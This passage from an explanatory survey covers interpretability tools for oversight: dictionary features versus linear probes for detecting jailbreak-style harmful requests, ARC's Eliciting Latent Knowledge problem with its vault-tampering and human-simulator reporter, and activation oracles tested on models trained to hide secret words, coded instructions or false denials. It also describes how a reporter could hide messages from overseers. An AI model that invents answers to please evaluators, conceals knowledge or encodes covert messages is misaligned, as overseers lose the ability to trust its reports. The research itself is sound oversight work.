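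Earlier work at Anthropic had found a small advantage for dictionary features by taking each feature's highest value across all the tokens in a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did this on 60 tasks, the share on which dictionaries won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% once they also let the raw-activation probes learn which tokens to use, so much of the apparent advantage had come from a weak baseline.

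A feature's label can seem plausible even when the feature misses cases the label covers. For example, one feature that seemed to represent mentions of living rooms had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on French translations. It did not respond to the French phrase at all. An overseer who trusted the label would have expected the feature to work in both languages.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a similar gap in 2025 on a task closer to oversight, detecting harmful requests to a chat version of Gemma 2. They trained classifiers on some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) and tested them on others, along with harmless requests that looked harmful. A linear probe on the raw activations scored 0.999 on the new data. Single dictionary features could not fit even the training data well. Classifiers with about 20 features could,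 but they generalised less well than the linear probe. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed about half the gap.

The researchers also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstructions, which draw on all the active features. On the new data, these probes scored 0.048 lower than probes on the raw activations, or 0.039 lower after the extra training on chats. On familiar data, the difference was about 0.002. The reconstructions therefore lost information that mattered mainly for unfamiliar requests, and no choice of dictionary features could have fully made up for that loss.

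A linear probe has an important advantage in these comparisons because it learns from labels which direction to read, while the dictionary has to represent everything in the activations without knowing the task. "Harmful intent" may also be a mixture of many concepts rather than one that Gemma stores separately, in which case its absence from the dictionary would not be an error. Even so, the results are discouraging for the use of dictionary features as detectors. Smith and colleagues made sparse autoencoders a lower research priority, and *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes the team's wider move towards methods it could test on practical tasks.

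Dictionaries were more useful for finding problems that nobody had labelled. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless requests detected question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected the data before training their linear probes, which presumably would otherwise have learned the same shortcut. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature for ungrammatical text that exposed wrong labels in a well-known grammar dataset. On the mislabelled sentences, the feature did better than a linear probe trained on the faulty labels. They later found that a linear probe could reveal the labelling problem too, though the dictionary had first led them to look.

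## The reporter in ARC's Eliciting Latent Knowledge

Researchers can score a probe for parts of speech, or a dictionary feature for harmful requests, because people can label the examples. Oversight is harder when the subject model has information about a situation that the people writing the labels lack. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train a tool that answers questions truthfully in such cases. They called this problem eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). They worked without experiments, looking for a case in which each training method they considered would produce a tool that invents its answers.

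### The diamond in the vault

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the example of an AI system that runs a vault holding a diamond. The system controls a building full of sensors and machinery, and the owners watch the room through a camera. A model called the predictor takes the video so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people.

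Many of the sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might replace the diamond with a fake, or put a screen in front of the camera that shows the diamond on its pedestal. The predicted video would look perfect, but the predictor could hardly predict it correctly without representing the tampering somewhere in its activations. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads those activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" The predictor is the subject model here, and the reporter is the oversight tool.

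People can label only what they understand, so the training questions come from simple situations, such as those where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. At least two kinds of reporter would answer all these questions correctly. To describe them, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the humans both reason with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams with arrows showing which facts depend on which.

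A direct translator converts the predictor's facts into human concepts. If the predictor records what is at every point in space, the translator finds the points the diamond occupies and checks whether they are inside the room. A human simulator reads only the actions and the predicted video, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

The two reporters give the same answers whenever people can tell what happened, which covers all the training data. If the tampering is good enough to fool people, the translator reports a theft and the simulator reports that the diamond is safe. This is a clear case of invention, because the simulator derives its answer from its own model of human reasoning and does not use the predictor's information about the theft. When the labels contain mistakes, training favours the simulator, because it reproduces them and the translator does not.

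Better labels don't solve the problem in the worst case. A person could operate the vault, try to fool other people and then label those tricks correctly. But a reporter could match those labels by simulating a very thorough observer who checks for every trick a human might think of. AI assistants could extend what humans understand, but the predictor may have learned things in training that would take far more effort to discover through science.

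### Limits on size and speed

Christiano and colleagues then looked for a penalty that would make training prefer the translator. Training would minimise

error on the labelled questions + λ × penalty,

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. They assume labels without mistakes, so both reporters have zero error and the penalty decides between them. A proposal fails if they can describe one plausible kind of predictor that defeats it. Their counterexamples therefore show that a method could fail, but not how often it would.

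A penalty on complexity may favor the translator over the simulator, but it can fail when the predictor is very large. The simulator has to contain the whole human model of the world, including how every concept relates to the others, while the translator only needs to specify where each concept appears in the predictor. But if a very large predictor models the world as atoms or fields, the translator may need a long and intricate rule to say how many people are in a room. The simulator doesn't need such a rule, because the simulator's length depends only on the human model.

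Suppose, using made-up figures, that people recognise 50 kinds of object and that it takes 20 numbers to describe how each kind behaves. A simulator needs all 1,000 numbers. A translator needs a description of each kind in the predictor's terms, which might take 4 numbers per kind if a small predictor represents whole objects, as people do, and 100 if a large one represents atoms. The table adds figures, also made up, for the computation needed to answer a question.

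| | Small predictor | Large predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the translator | 200 numbers | 5,000 numbers |
| Length of the simulator | 1,000 numbers | 1,000 numbers |
| Translator's steps per question | 400 | 1,000,000 |
| Simulator's steps per question | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Reporter that either penalty favours | Translator | Simulator |

With the large predictor, any penalty on length favours the simulator, and a heavier penalty favours it more. If λ is 0.00001, the translator's extra 4,000 numbers add 0.04 to its penalty, so training would favour the translator only if the simulator got more than 4% of the training questions wrong. By assumption, the simulator gets none wrong. A fixed limit of 2,000 numbers would allow the simulator and exclude the translator. Removing the limit would not produce a translator either, because nothing in training would then distinguish the two.

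The usual argument for a weak probe assumes that inventing an answer takes more capacity than reading one. This held for Hewitt and Liang, who could reduce memorising by shrinking their probes. In ARC's vault example, inventing an answer may take less capacity, so weakening the reporter can leave it unable to read the answer but still able to invent one.

Christiano and colleagues give a more exact version set in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by three fixed rules. The predictor tracks every cell. People see only the total number of live cells in large blocks, and think in terms of objects that move, flicker or stay still. The translator must store the pattern of cells for each object, so its length grows in proportion to the size of the pattern. The simulator stores only how the objects behave, and they assume that this description grows more slowly. If the patterns are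 large enough, the translator is longer and slower than the simulator.

A penalty on computation time is more promising than the table suggests, because the amount of computation the simulator needs may not be fixed. Inference can be extremely hard, and the predictor has already done much of it. The translator can reuse that work, and this advantage might grow along with the predictor. However, the training questions may not require any hard inference. A question about the contents of an encrypted message is hard, but probably neither reporter could answer it. For the penalty to work, the training data needs questions whose answers the predictor has already computed, but which the simulator could answer only with a great deal of computation. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that such a dataset exists.

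ARC also considered penalising a reporter for using results that the predictor computes late. The predicted video comes last, so the simulator should have to wait for it, while the translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out where the diamond is. The counterexample is a robber who first tampers with the camera, and will take the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the tampering has succeeded, people will certainly believe the diamond is safe, but it is not yet certain whether the robber will steal it. A reporter under pressure to answer early would say the diamond is safe.

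### Tying the reporter to one predictor

A translator depends on the details of its predictor. For example, it might detect the diamond by checking whether the 38th and 187th nodes are equal, which would give nonsense with a predictor where those nodes meant something else. But a simulator works with any predictor that represents the video in the same way. Christiano and colleagues therefore proposed penalising reporters that work with many different predictors.

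This is the same idea as rewarding a reporter for helping to compress the predictor. Anyone who has the human model and a correct translation already knows a good deal about the predictor, so specifying the rest should take less. The quantity to minimise is

length of the reporter + length of the predictor once the reporter is known.

Suppose the large predictor takes 100,000 numbers to describe. In the best case, the translator's 5,000 numbers shorten the predictor's description by 5,000, so the total stays at 100,000. The simulator's 1,000 numbers don't shorten it at all, so the total is 101,000 and the translator is preferred.

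The counterexample is a predictor that has a huge number of parts but follows simple rules, like the Game of Life. If it takes only 300 numbers to describe, the translator can save at most 300, so its total is at least 5,000, compared with 1,300 for the simulator. A simulator could even be designed to work with only one predictor, by storing those 300 numbers, checking a few nodes against them, and answering nonsense if they don't match. Christiano and colleagues consider the question open, because a predictor of the real world also needs information about the world's starting state, including what people are like, which would be hard to describe briefly.

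The last family of penalties in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" targets patterns across many answers. Suppose the predictor has learned that a certain action often leads to tampering, but people don't know this. After this action, the predictor gives tampering a 49% chance and a successful defence of the diamond a 1% chance, so the diamond looks safe in about half of all cases. People consider the two explanations equally unlikely, so the simulator divides these cases evenly between them. It reports tampering 25% of the time and a safe diamond 25% of the time, but almost never both. If the two events were independent, they would occur together about 6% of the time. A penalty on such suspicious correlations would count against the simulator.

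To avoid the penalty, a simulator could learn where human expectations are wrong and adjust its answers to hide the pattern. Running the full predictor many times to find those errors would take a lot of computation. But a model only twice the size of the human one might reveal enough of them, and if the predictor is a trillion times larger than that model, the simulator still needs far less computation than translation. Christiano and colleagues call this argument "very far from watertight" and think some check of this kind might still give translation a large advantage.

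### What the 2022 prize added

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new proposals. Its *ELK prize results* report that it received 197 entries and awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 in total. ARC gave prizes to proposals that survived every counterexample it had published by then, and described a new counterexample to each.

One group of entries proposed recognising the simulator by its contents. A simulator includes a model of human reasoning, so another AI should be able to use its activations to predict what people will do. Training could penalise reporters that are useful in this way. ARC's counterexample is a disguised simulator, which gives the same answers but has internals so scrambled that no other model can use them. In the example with the large predictor, the disguise could take up to 4,000 numbers before the simulator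 became longer than the translator. Many other tests have the same weakness, because passing them adds a limited amount to the simulator's length, while the translator's length can keep growing.

Other entries made the reporter's answers useful for some further task. Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and Ramana Kumar proposed a bottleneck, in which the predictor must ask the reporter questions and predict the rest of the video from the answers. A translator would earn more reward than a simulator because its answers would allow better predictions. A simulator would pass on only what a person could infer, and so would leave out information that the predictor needs. This works only if predicting some training cases well requires more understanding than a human has.

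The bottleneck also needs protection against hidden messages. A reporter can pass information to the predictor through its choice of words, or through arbitrary answers to questions that people can't check. Designers can restrict the wording, allow only a few possible answers and require the answers to be consistent. But a reporter could still encode information by choosing which of many believable worlds to describe. In an extreme case, it could hide a code in claims about the far side of the Moon. Even its answer about whether somebody has tampered with the camera could carry part of the message. These entries won prizes because ARC saw this as a more pessimistic assumption than the ones it had made before. Researchers have since trained decoders with related bottlenecks.

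Two winning entries proposed limiting the reporter's input by compressing the predictor's state so that it still supports answers to many questions but no longer reveals the video. This should make it harder for the reporter to simulate a person watching the video. However, the compressor could run that simulation itself and store only the resulting human beliefs, which would be a very efficient way to encode the answers that training rewards. ARC was not sure that this would be computationally feasible.

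Another proposal directly addresses the translator's growth. Developers would train a series of predictors, each slightly more complex than the last, and penalise only the change from one reporter to the next. In the example, a translator that starts at 200 numbers and gains 40 at each of 120 stages ends at 5,000. Switching to a simulator would take 1,000 numbers at a single stage, so the penalty favours the translator at every stage. ARC's counterexample is a predictor that at some point starts to model the world in a second, unrelated way, such as in terms of cells as well as moving objects. If translating the new form takes more than 1,000 numbers at once, the penalty favours a simulator for that part. The reporter would then translate some of the predictor's knowledge and invent answers about the rest.

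For practical use, Christiano and colleagues suggested training many reporters with different data and penalties, and treating a plan as unsafe if any of them reports tampering. This protects overseers as long as at least one reporter detects each problem. It stops working if training rewards reporters for giving alarming answers or merely for disagreeing.

### How complex a translation has to be

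The counterexamples depend on translation becoming very complex, and researchers disagree about how complex it can get. Some argue that ELK is intractable if there is no limit, because any training process searches only up to some level of complexity and can't give much weight to each of infinitely many complicated candidates.

The opposing argument is that a translator can't be arbitrarily complex relative to the predictor. Christiano and colleagues informally count a fact as known if some feature of the predictor's computation tracks it and thereby lowers the predictor's error. The predictor has then already done the relevant computation. At worst, a translator would repeat that computation and add a fixed amount of machinery for human concepts. Training both together might therefore take few more resources than training the predictor alone. Even if a translator is feasible, training might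 still produce the simulator if it needs fewer resources.

Critics reply that this definition leaves out facts that overseers need. A predictor might store the positions of the diamond and the walls without ever comparing them, as in the two-bit example. The reporter would have to make the comparison, and other questions could require much longer calculations. Or the predictor might work out that a screen hides the room, after which nothing behind the screen affects the video. By a strict reading of the definition, the predictor would then not know whether the diamond was still there.

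An owner who wants to keep the diamond isn't harmed if the reporter compares the positions itself. The owner is asking about the diamond, and the answer is true even if the predictor never drew that conclusion. A translator can therefore do some computation of its own, as long as it starts from what the predictor represents about the room and not from how the room looks on camera. The owner also needs answers to only a few questions. Breaking each question on a fixed list into simpler ones can bound the list's complexity, but it doesn't show how to make training find the right reporter.

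### Structure and motive

*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* argues that the term "human simulator" misplaces the difficulty by suggesting a reporter that tries to please people. A reporter trained on questions that humans can answer may simply learn to reason about the video for itself, much as a human would. It could aim to answer correctly and still fail on harder questions, because its training never gave it more than human ability. On this view, the goal is a reporter with the right structure, one that reads its answers from the predictor instead of working them out alone.

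This explains why ARC's penalties concern size, speed and dependence on the predictor, and why an instruction to be honest would not be enough. But a reporter that reads from the predictor may still answer untruthfully. A good predictor probably contains a model of human beliefs, and the reporter could read "people will think the diamond is safe" from it instead of "the diamond is safe". The essay acknowledges this as a separate obstacle, which ARC had set aside because preventing a reporter from using the predictor's model of humans would not stop it from building its own.

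### A theorem and its limits

In June 2026, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, gave part of ARC's argument a formal proof. They describe the world as a network of variables that includes the AI's answer and the evaluation it receives. An answer y to a question about a variable Y is honest if the AI considers it the most probable value given its observations o:

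Pr(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr(Y = y′ | o) for every possible value y′,

where the probabilities are the AI's own. They call an agent robustly capable if it earns as much of the training reward as possible under every change in its circumstances.

One example is an AI that learns to judge whether code is correct from an engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, the policies "say what is correct" and "say what the engineer would conclude" earn the same reward in training, but they differ on code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to find. The main theorem covers any evaluator that makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. If the training method is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable across the training conditions, it may produce one that simulates the evaluator. A companion theorem states that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an agent can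 learn to predict, every robustly capable agent will simulate the evaluator, under some technical conditions.

The main theorem shows that correct feedback on answers alone cannot guarantee an honest reporter. It does not show how likely a simulator is. It also assumes that the AI and its developers divide the world into the same variables, so it leaves out the capacity a reporter would need to translate the AI's variables into the developers', on which ARC's counterexamples depend. The theorem does not rule out penalising reporters for being large or slow, because such a penalty can favour some reporters over others. However, ARC's counterexamples explain why a limit on capacity may favour a dishonest reporter over the honest one.

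*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a language model on judgments from evaluators of varying quality, tells the model which quality applies, and then asks for the standard of an ideal evaluator when the model is in use. The Alignment Research Center had considered a similar idea among the prize entries, with labels marked by how careful the evaluator was. It objected that a model may learn what people at each level would say, and then behave badly when given a level that no real evaluator has reached.

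ARC moved towards a different plan, which its article *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* sets out. Researchers would first find an explanation for an important behaviour of the model, such as predicting that the camera will show a diamond, and then check whether it still accounts for the behaviour in a new case. If the model usually predicts this because the diamond is there, a prediction made for some other reason would be a warning. The plan requires a precise definition of an explanation and a way to find explanations specific enough to distinguish the two cases. ARC named finding such explanations as the main technical risk because it had no simple argument that this was feasible.

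## Decoders that answer questions about activations

ARC's reporter was a thought experiment, but since 2024 researchers have built tools that do much the same job. A language model receives activations from another model and a question in plain English, and writes an answer. Overseers can ask about anything without labeling examples for each new question, but this approach doesn't keep the tool weak. A decoder built on a model with 8 billion parameters can already name the currency of most countries from its own knowledge.

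### Putting an activation into another model's prompt

A researcher inserts an activation by writing a prompt with a placeholder, running the decoder, and overwriting the placeholder's vector at some layer with one saved from the subject model. The later layers then process the inserted vector as if it belonged to a word in the prompt. The decoder is usually a copy of the subject model, so that both use the same coordinates.

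Patchscopes, a method that Asma Ghandeharioun and colleagues published in 2024, needs no training when the decoder is the same model that produced the activation. It replaces the x in a prompt such as "The official currency of x" with a single activation, usually from the last token, and the decoder continues the sentence. Researchers often insert the activation at each layer of the decoder in turn, which gives 32 answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama, and count the question as answered correctly if any of them contains the right answer.

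LatentQA, from Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Jacob Steinhardt, trains the decoder using conversations in which the subject model has a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation), such as an instruction to talk like a pirate. The decoder receives one layer's activations for all the tokens in part of the conversation, and training adjusts it until it correctly answers questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?"

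Activation oracles are LatentQA decoders with more varied training and a different way of inserting activations. If h is the placeholder's own vector and v is the subject model's activation, the new vector is

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖,

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. For example, if h is (3, 4), which has length 5, and v is (0, 20), the formula shrinks v to (0, 5) and gives (3, 9). The decoder therefore learns the direction of each activation but not its length. *Activation Oracles* explains that overwriting the placeholder, as LatentQA does, had made the lengths of vectors grow as much as 100,000-fold during training.

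The training mix has a million examples:

| Task | Examples | What the decoder must do |
|---|---|---|
| Context prediction | 600,000 | Write the tokens that came just before or just after the activations, in web pages and chats |
| Classification | 336,000 | Answer yes-or-no questions about, for instance, a text's sentiment, truth or verb tense |
| System-prompt questions | 64,000 | Answer questions from the LatentQA data |

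The activations come from layers a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the subject model. Context prediction needs no human labels, so its dataset can grow to any size. But in half of those examples the decoder has to predict the preceding text, which directly trains it in text inversion.

### Secrets that the text does not contain

The main evidence for activation oracles comes from subject models that researchers had trained to keep a secret. Twenty copies of Gemma-2-9B each gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold" or "moon", without ever saying it. The oracle had been trained only on activations from the original Gemma. The researchers demanded the word from each copy, then asked the oracle what the word was. The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

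In another test, a 70-billion-parameter Llama followed coded instructions that it had learned not to reveal. The oracle recovered these instructions 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method. The oracle also beat the earlier interpretability methods at identifying the user gender that a model had learned to assume. Methods that used only the model's text beat the oracle on one of the three tasks.

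The oracle could also describe what further training had changed. The researchers ran an original model and a retrained copy on the same harmless prompt, a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist, and gave the oracle the difference between their activations. An AI agent then used the oracle's descriptions to work out what the copy had learned. Its average score was about 2 out of 5, which meant it had identified the topic, such as risky financial advice. A specialised method that needed tuning for each task did equally well.

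Neither the secret words nor the retraining topics appeared in the prompts, so text inversion can't explain these results. The oracle must have detected something that training had added to the activations. It was still wrong about the secret word four times out of five, and *Activation Oracles* notes that the oracle often answers even when its confidence is low.

### A baseline without activations

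Millicent Li and colleagues asked whether earlier tests of decoders had required activations. The tests used six sets of facts, such as the currency of a country, the sport an athlete plays and the company behind a product. For example, the subject model read a phrase that mentioned a country, and the decoder had to name that country's currency from the subject model's activations. For a text-only baseline, the researchers gave the phrase and the question to an ordinary copy of the model. The table shows accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B.

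| Facts | Patchscopes | LatentQA decoder | Text-only baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Food's country | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Athlete's position | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Product's company | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Star's constellation | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

On average, the trained decoder did no better than a baseline model that never saw the activations. With Ministral-8B, another open model, the decoder averaged 0.61 and the baseline 0.68. The Llama decoder had a statistically significant lead on both questions about athletes, but this may be an artefact of the scoring, which counted only the first 20 tokens of each answer and so penalised the baseline for wordy answers.

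Despite the tie, the decoder may have used what the subject model had computed. These tests can't settle this because the two models have the same factual knowledge. A decoder that recovers the word "Japan" from the activations can supply "yen" by itself.

### Recovering the text first

Li and colleagues next tested whether activations preserve enough of the text for this to work. They trained a separate model, an inverter, on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its activations at layer 15. With the activations of every token, the inverter was nearly perfect, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlap in wording. With only the last token's activation, the best inverter scored 13. The reconstructions kept the structure of the text but lost the details. For example, "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005".

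They then gave the reconstructed texts to an ordinary Llama and asked the same questions about topics such as currencies and athletes. Its accuracy averaged 0.64 with texts rebuilt from all the activations, the same as the LatentQA decoder's, and 0.31 with texts rebuilt from single activations. Patchscopes scored 0.38 with 32 attempts at each question, but about 0.10 with one attempt.

Text inversion could therefore explain all of the trained decoder's success on these tests. A decoder that relies on it resembles the human-simulating reporter that worried ARC, which also answers from what is outwardly observable. Limiting the decoder to one activation makes text inversion harder, but a decoder that has only the gist tends to fill in plausible details, as the stadium example shows.

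### Facts about people who do not exist

To separate the subject model's knowledge from the decoder's, Li and colleagues invented people and trained the subject model on biographies of them and interviews with them. Each person had a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, kind of music and board game. The subject model then read only "My name is" and one of the people's names, and the decoder answered questions about that person.

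The invented people came in three versions. In the plausible version, Mohammad Aziz was from Pakistan and liked cricket. In the shuffled version, he was from France and liked skiing. In the fantasy version, both the names and the facts were new. For example, Gravos Brixuna was from Veloria and played zephyrball. The researchers later built a larger fantasy set, with 200 people and at most ten possible answers to each question, and taught some of it to the decoder too. The table gives average accuracy over the six questions.

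| What the models had learned | LatentQA decoder | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|
| Subject model: plausible facts | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Subject model: shuffled facts | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Subject model: fantasy facts | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Both models: larger fantasy set | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Decoder only: larger fantasy set | 0.27 | 0.37 |

The shuffled version gives the clearest sign that the LatentQA decoder invents answers. The decoder was right only 3% of the time about the country that the subject model had learned. When the researchers scored the same setup against the plausible facts, which this subject model had never been taught, the decoder's answers about the country matched 94% of the time. It had apparently recovered the person's name and guessed the country from it. However, the subject model was also a Llama and may have kept the same stereotype about names and countries from its original training,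 so the decoder may have read some of these answers from the activations instead of guessing them.

The zeros for the fantasy facts are harder to interpret, because the decoders may have missed the facts or the activations may have contained little information about them. The subject model had learned the facts, since it completed about 70% of direct prompts about them correctly. But it had little need to recall a favourite food while processing "My name is Gravos Brixuna". In the larger fantasy set, a linear probe on similar activations averaged only 0.25.

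When only the decoder had been trained on the fantasy facts, it would have scored zero if it had reported only information from the subject model. It scored above zero, so Li and colleagues conclude that it answered from what it had learned in its own training.

However, with at most ten possible answers, a decoder that has learned only the list and picks from it at random is right at least 10% of the time. The LatentQA decoder scored above this minimum, from 0.12 for countries to 0.45 for foods, but the chance rate is higher for questions with fewer answers or one very common answer. For Patchscopes, 32 independent guesses would include the right answer with probability 1 − 0.9³², or about 97%, so its scores of 0.24 to 0.50 are no evidence that it recalled anything about a particular person.

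What the decoder already knew also suggests that it guessed a good deal. Before it learned to read activations, it correctly completed about 69% of direct prompts about the people in its training data. If it had recognised the names and recalled the facts, it should have scored well above 0.27, unless the later training had damaged its memory. The scores don't show how much of its success came from recall and how much from luck, but its answers were inventions either way, because the subject model had never encountered these people.

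To measure the effect of repeated guessing on the shuffled facts, the researchers gave an ordinary Llama 32 attempts and no activations. It averaged 0.08, close to the 0.12 for Patchscopes, and did best on the same two questions as Patchscopes, about sports and board games.

*Activation Oracles* repeated the persona test with 100 new people and shuffled facts. On the open models, accuracy was about 5% for an untrained decoder and about 14% for an oracle with the full training mix. It reached 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. Many answers applied to only three to five of the 100 people, so always giving the same answer would usually score below 14%. The oracles therefore seem to have read some of what only the subject models had learned, though they missed most of it.

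### Tests on safety tasks

In March 2026, other researchers tried the published oracles on questions an overseer might ask, mostly with Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, as the subject model. The most informative test kept the text fixed and changed what came before it. Qwen worked on 25 problems, each in a complete version and a version missing a necessary figure. The researchers took 54 fragments that appeared in its reasoning on both versions and didn't reveal which version it was working on, such as "That means we only need to".

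The oracle gave the same verdict on both versions in 53 of the 54 cases. It never identified the missing information, and in 59% of cases where the problem was complete, it reported that something was missing. A tool that responded only to the words would behave like this. But Qwen's activations may not have contained the fact that a figure was missing, in which case the oracle could not have found it there.

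The oracle also invented numbers. When the researchers asked it what answer Qwen was about to give to an arithmetic problem, it kept producing 10 and 12, whether the answer was 138 or −8,369.

Results on censored topics were hard to interpret because the oracle and Qwen had learned the same information. Qwen's training covered the persecution of Falun Gong and the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, but it gives evasive answers about them. The oracle correctly reported that Qwen was withholding information. However, an ordinary copy of Qwen did about as well when given the transcript, and the oracle sometimes revealed more when it received no activations. The oracle's training had apparently weakened its censorship, so it could answer from what it had already learned.

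In a more successful test, the researchers pushed Qwen's activations towards the concept of a pirate, but too slightly to noticeably affect its writing. A language model that read the text found nothing unusual, but the oracle detected the change. This is good evidence that the oracle read the activations, although the test involved only one concept, which the researchers had added directly. A concept added this way is probably easier to detect than a state that arises naturally.

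In a multiple-choice test about why Qwen was changing course in its reasoning, the oracle got 66% right, compared with 47% for a language model that saw only the last few tokens. The test had only 15 questions, so the difference is about three answers.

### Better training and better questions

Bauer and colleagues blamed many of these failures on the training data. LatentQA asks for details of a system prompt, which may not be recoverable from the activations, so training on it can reward guessing. They replaced it with questions written by a language model, which split the subject model's written reasoning in two and asked about the second part. Each question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. They also trained on the subject model's own writing, used activations from five neighbouring layers and inserted them more strongly.

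The researchers measured the effect with AObench, a set of tests designed to resist text inversion, on which chance performance scores 0. The new questions alone raised the score from 0.244 to 0.310, and all the changes together raised it to 0.435. The new oracle also did substantially better on the AObench test that checks whether its answer changes when the same tokens come from different contexts. The researchers describe the overall gain in capability as marginal and say that the oracles still hallucinate frequently.

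They also argue that some earlier tests underrated the original oracle. When asked whether a model was being sycophantic (changing its answer to please the user), that oracle nearly always answered no, so its accuracy was 50%. But it gave "yes" a higher probability when the model really was sycophantic, so its AUROC was 0.83. The March tests measured an AUROC of only 0.60 on a similar task, so the tendency to answer no can't explain the whole difference.

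In one of their early experiments, they trained a second model on the same task but gave it the preceding text instead of the activations, and it performed about as well as the oracle. They don't consider this strong evidence. If the result held generally, oracles would be no better than text-only models at monitoring, though they could still be used to find which activations contain a given piece of information.

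Another response makes text inversion a deliberate and visible step. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) trained a decoder to reconstruct the source text from one activation without seeing any question. A separate model then answers questions from the reconstruction alone, so a person can check what information it had. Further training rewarded reconstructions that preserved the gist, details and proper names.

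This method also allows a smaller decoder. On activations from an 8-billion-parameter Llama, a 4-billion-parameter decoder scored 0.62, compared with 0.48 for a LatentQA decoder and 0.42 for an activation oracle, both built on Llama. The small decoder had scored 0.39 before the extra training, so its size had not been the main limit. But all the questions were about the source text. The method makes it easier to see where an answer came from and is not meant to find what the subject model added.

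### Checking whether an answer is stable

An overseer can also ask the same question several times. On the secret-word task, Bauer and colleagues found that single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When they kept only the cases in which at least eight of ten answers agreed, 94.3% were right, but this discarded four fifths of the cases.

In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) tested five ways to estimate confidence on four oracles. Having the oracle score each possible answer worked best when an auditor could list the answers in advance. For free text, measuring agreement across 20 samples worked best. Asking the oracle to state its confidence as a number was useless on all four.

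Checking for agreement between attempts filters out answers that vary, but it would not catch an invented answer that the oracle repeats every time, such as the 10 and 12 in the arithmetic test.

A decoder that is good at ranking lies above honest answers may still miss many lies when false alarms are kept rare. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes an oracle used to distinguish false denials by models with hidden goals from honest answers. Its AUROC was between 0.80 and 1.00 on eight models. At a threshold that allowed 2% false alarms, it caught 6% of one model's lies and between 13% and 99% of the lies from each of the other seven.

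### An oracle that stopped reporting a word

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on the model that an overseer suspects can make the oracle worse at the task it is needed for. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to each hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon", and trained a separate oracle on the activations of each copy.

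The effect was clearest for copies that gave hints and had trained only on the word game. An oracle trained on the original Qwen named the hidden word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on copies that hid a different word and 35% for oracles trained on copies that hid the same word. When a subject model hid both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on a copy that hid "leaf" tended to miss "leaf" and find "moon", while the oracle trained on a copy that hid "moon" tended to do the reverse.

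The word was still present inside the oracle. A linear probe on the oracle's activations could identify it far more often than chance. The probe might have recognised some other trace of the copy's training, but another test supports the same conclusion. When the researchers removed the oracle's training from its middle layers alone, the probability it gave to the hidden word rose again.

The oracle may have learned to disregard the word because it was present in all the training activations but was never part of a correct answer. The result comes from only one small model and five words, but it shows that capable tools can also omit information, since this oracle had plenty of capacity and had taken in the information. The failing oracles were also often confident in their wrong answers, so an overseer could not have relied on low confidence to spot the errors.

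### Controls that separate reading from invention

Using a different model as the decoder to avoid shared knowledge can greatly reduce accuracy. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's activations, accuracy on the six sets of facts fell to between 0.00 and 0.20. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) attributes the advantage of reading one's own activations to architecture, since a model already works in its own coordinates and a different model first has to learn them. Zhao and colleagues' smaller decoder shows that better training can overcome this disadvantage, at least for recovering text. For now, most decoders share their subject model's knowledge, so overseers have to rely on controls.

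| Control | What it can establish |
|---|---|
| Give the same model all the preceding text, with the same training but no activations | Whether the activations add anything to the text |
| Give the decoder no activations, or unrelated ones, and the same number of attempts | How much comes from its own knowledge and from lucky guesses |
| Keep the tokens the same and change the earlier context | Whether the answer depends on more than the nearby words |
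| Keep the whole text the same and change the subject model's training | Whether the answer depends on what that model learned |
| Test information that a probe can already read from the same activations | Whether a failure is the decoder's fault |

The third control is weaker than it looks because activations can carry traces of earlier text as well as conclusions drawn from it. In one of the tests from March 2026, researchers changed an earlier step in Qwen's reasoning and asked the oracle why Qwen was about to reconsider. Whenever the oracle correctly updated its answer, it repeated a keyword from just before the tokens whose activations it received.

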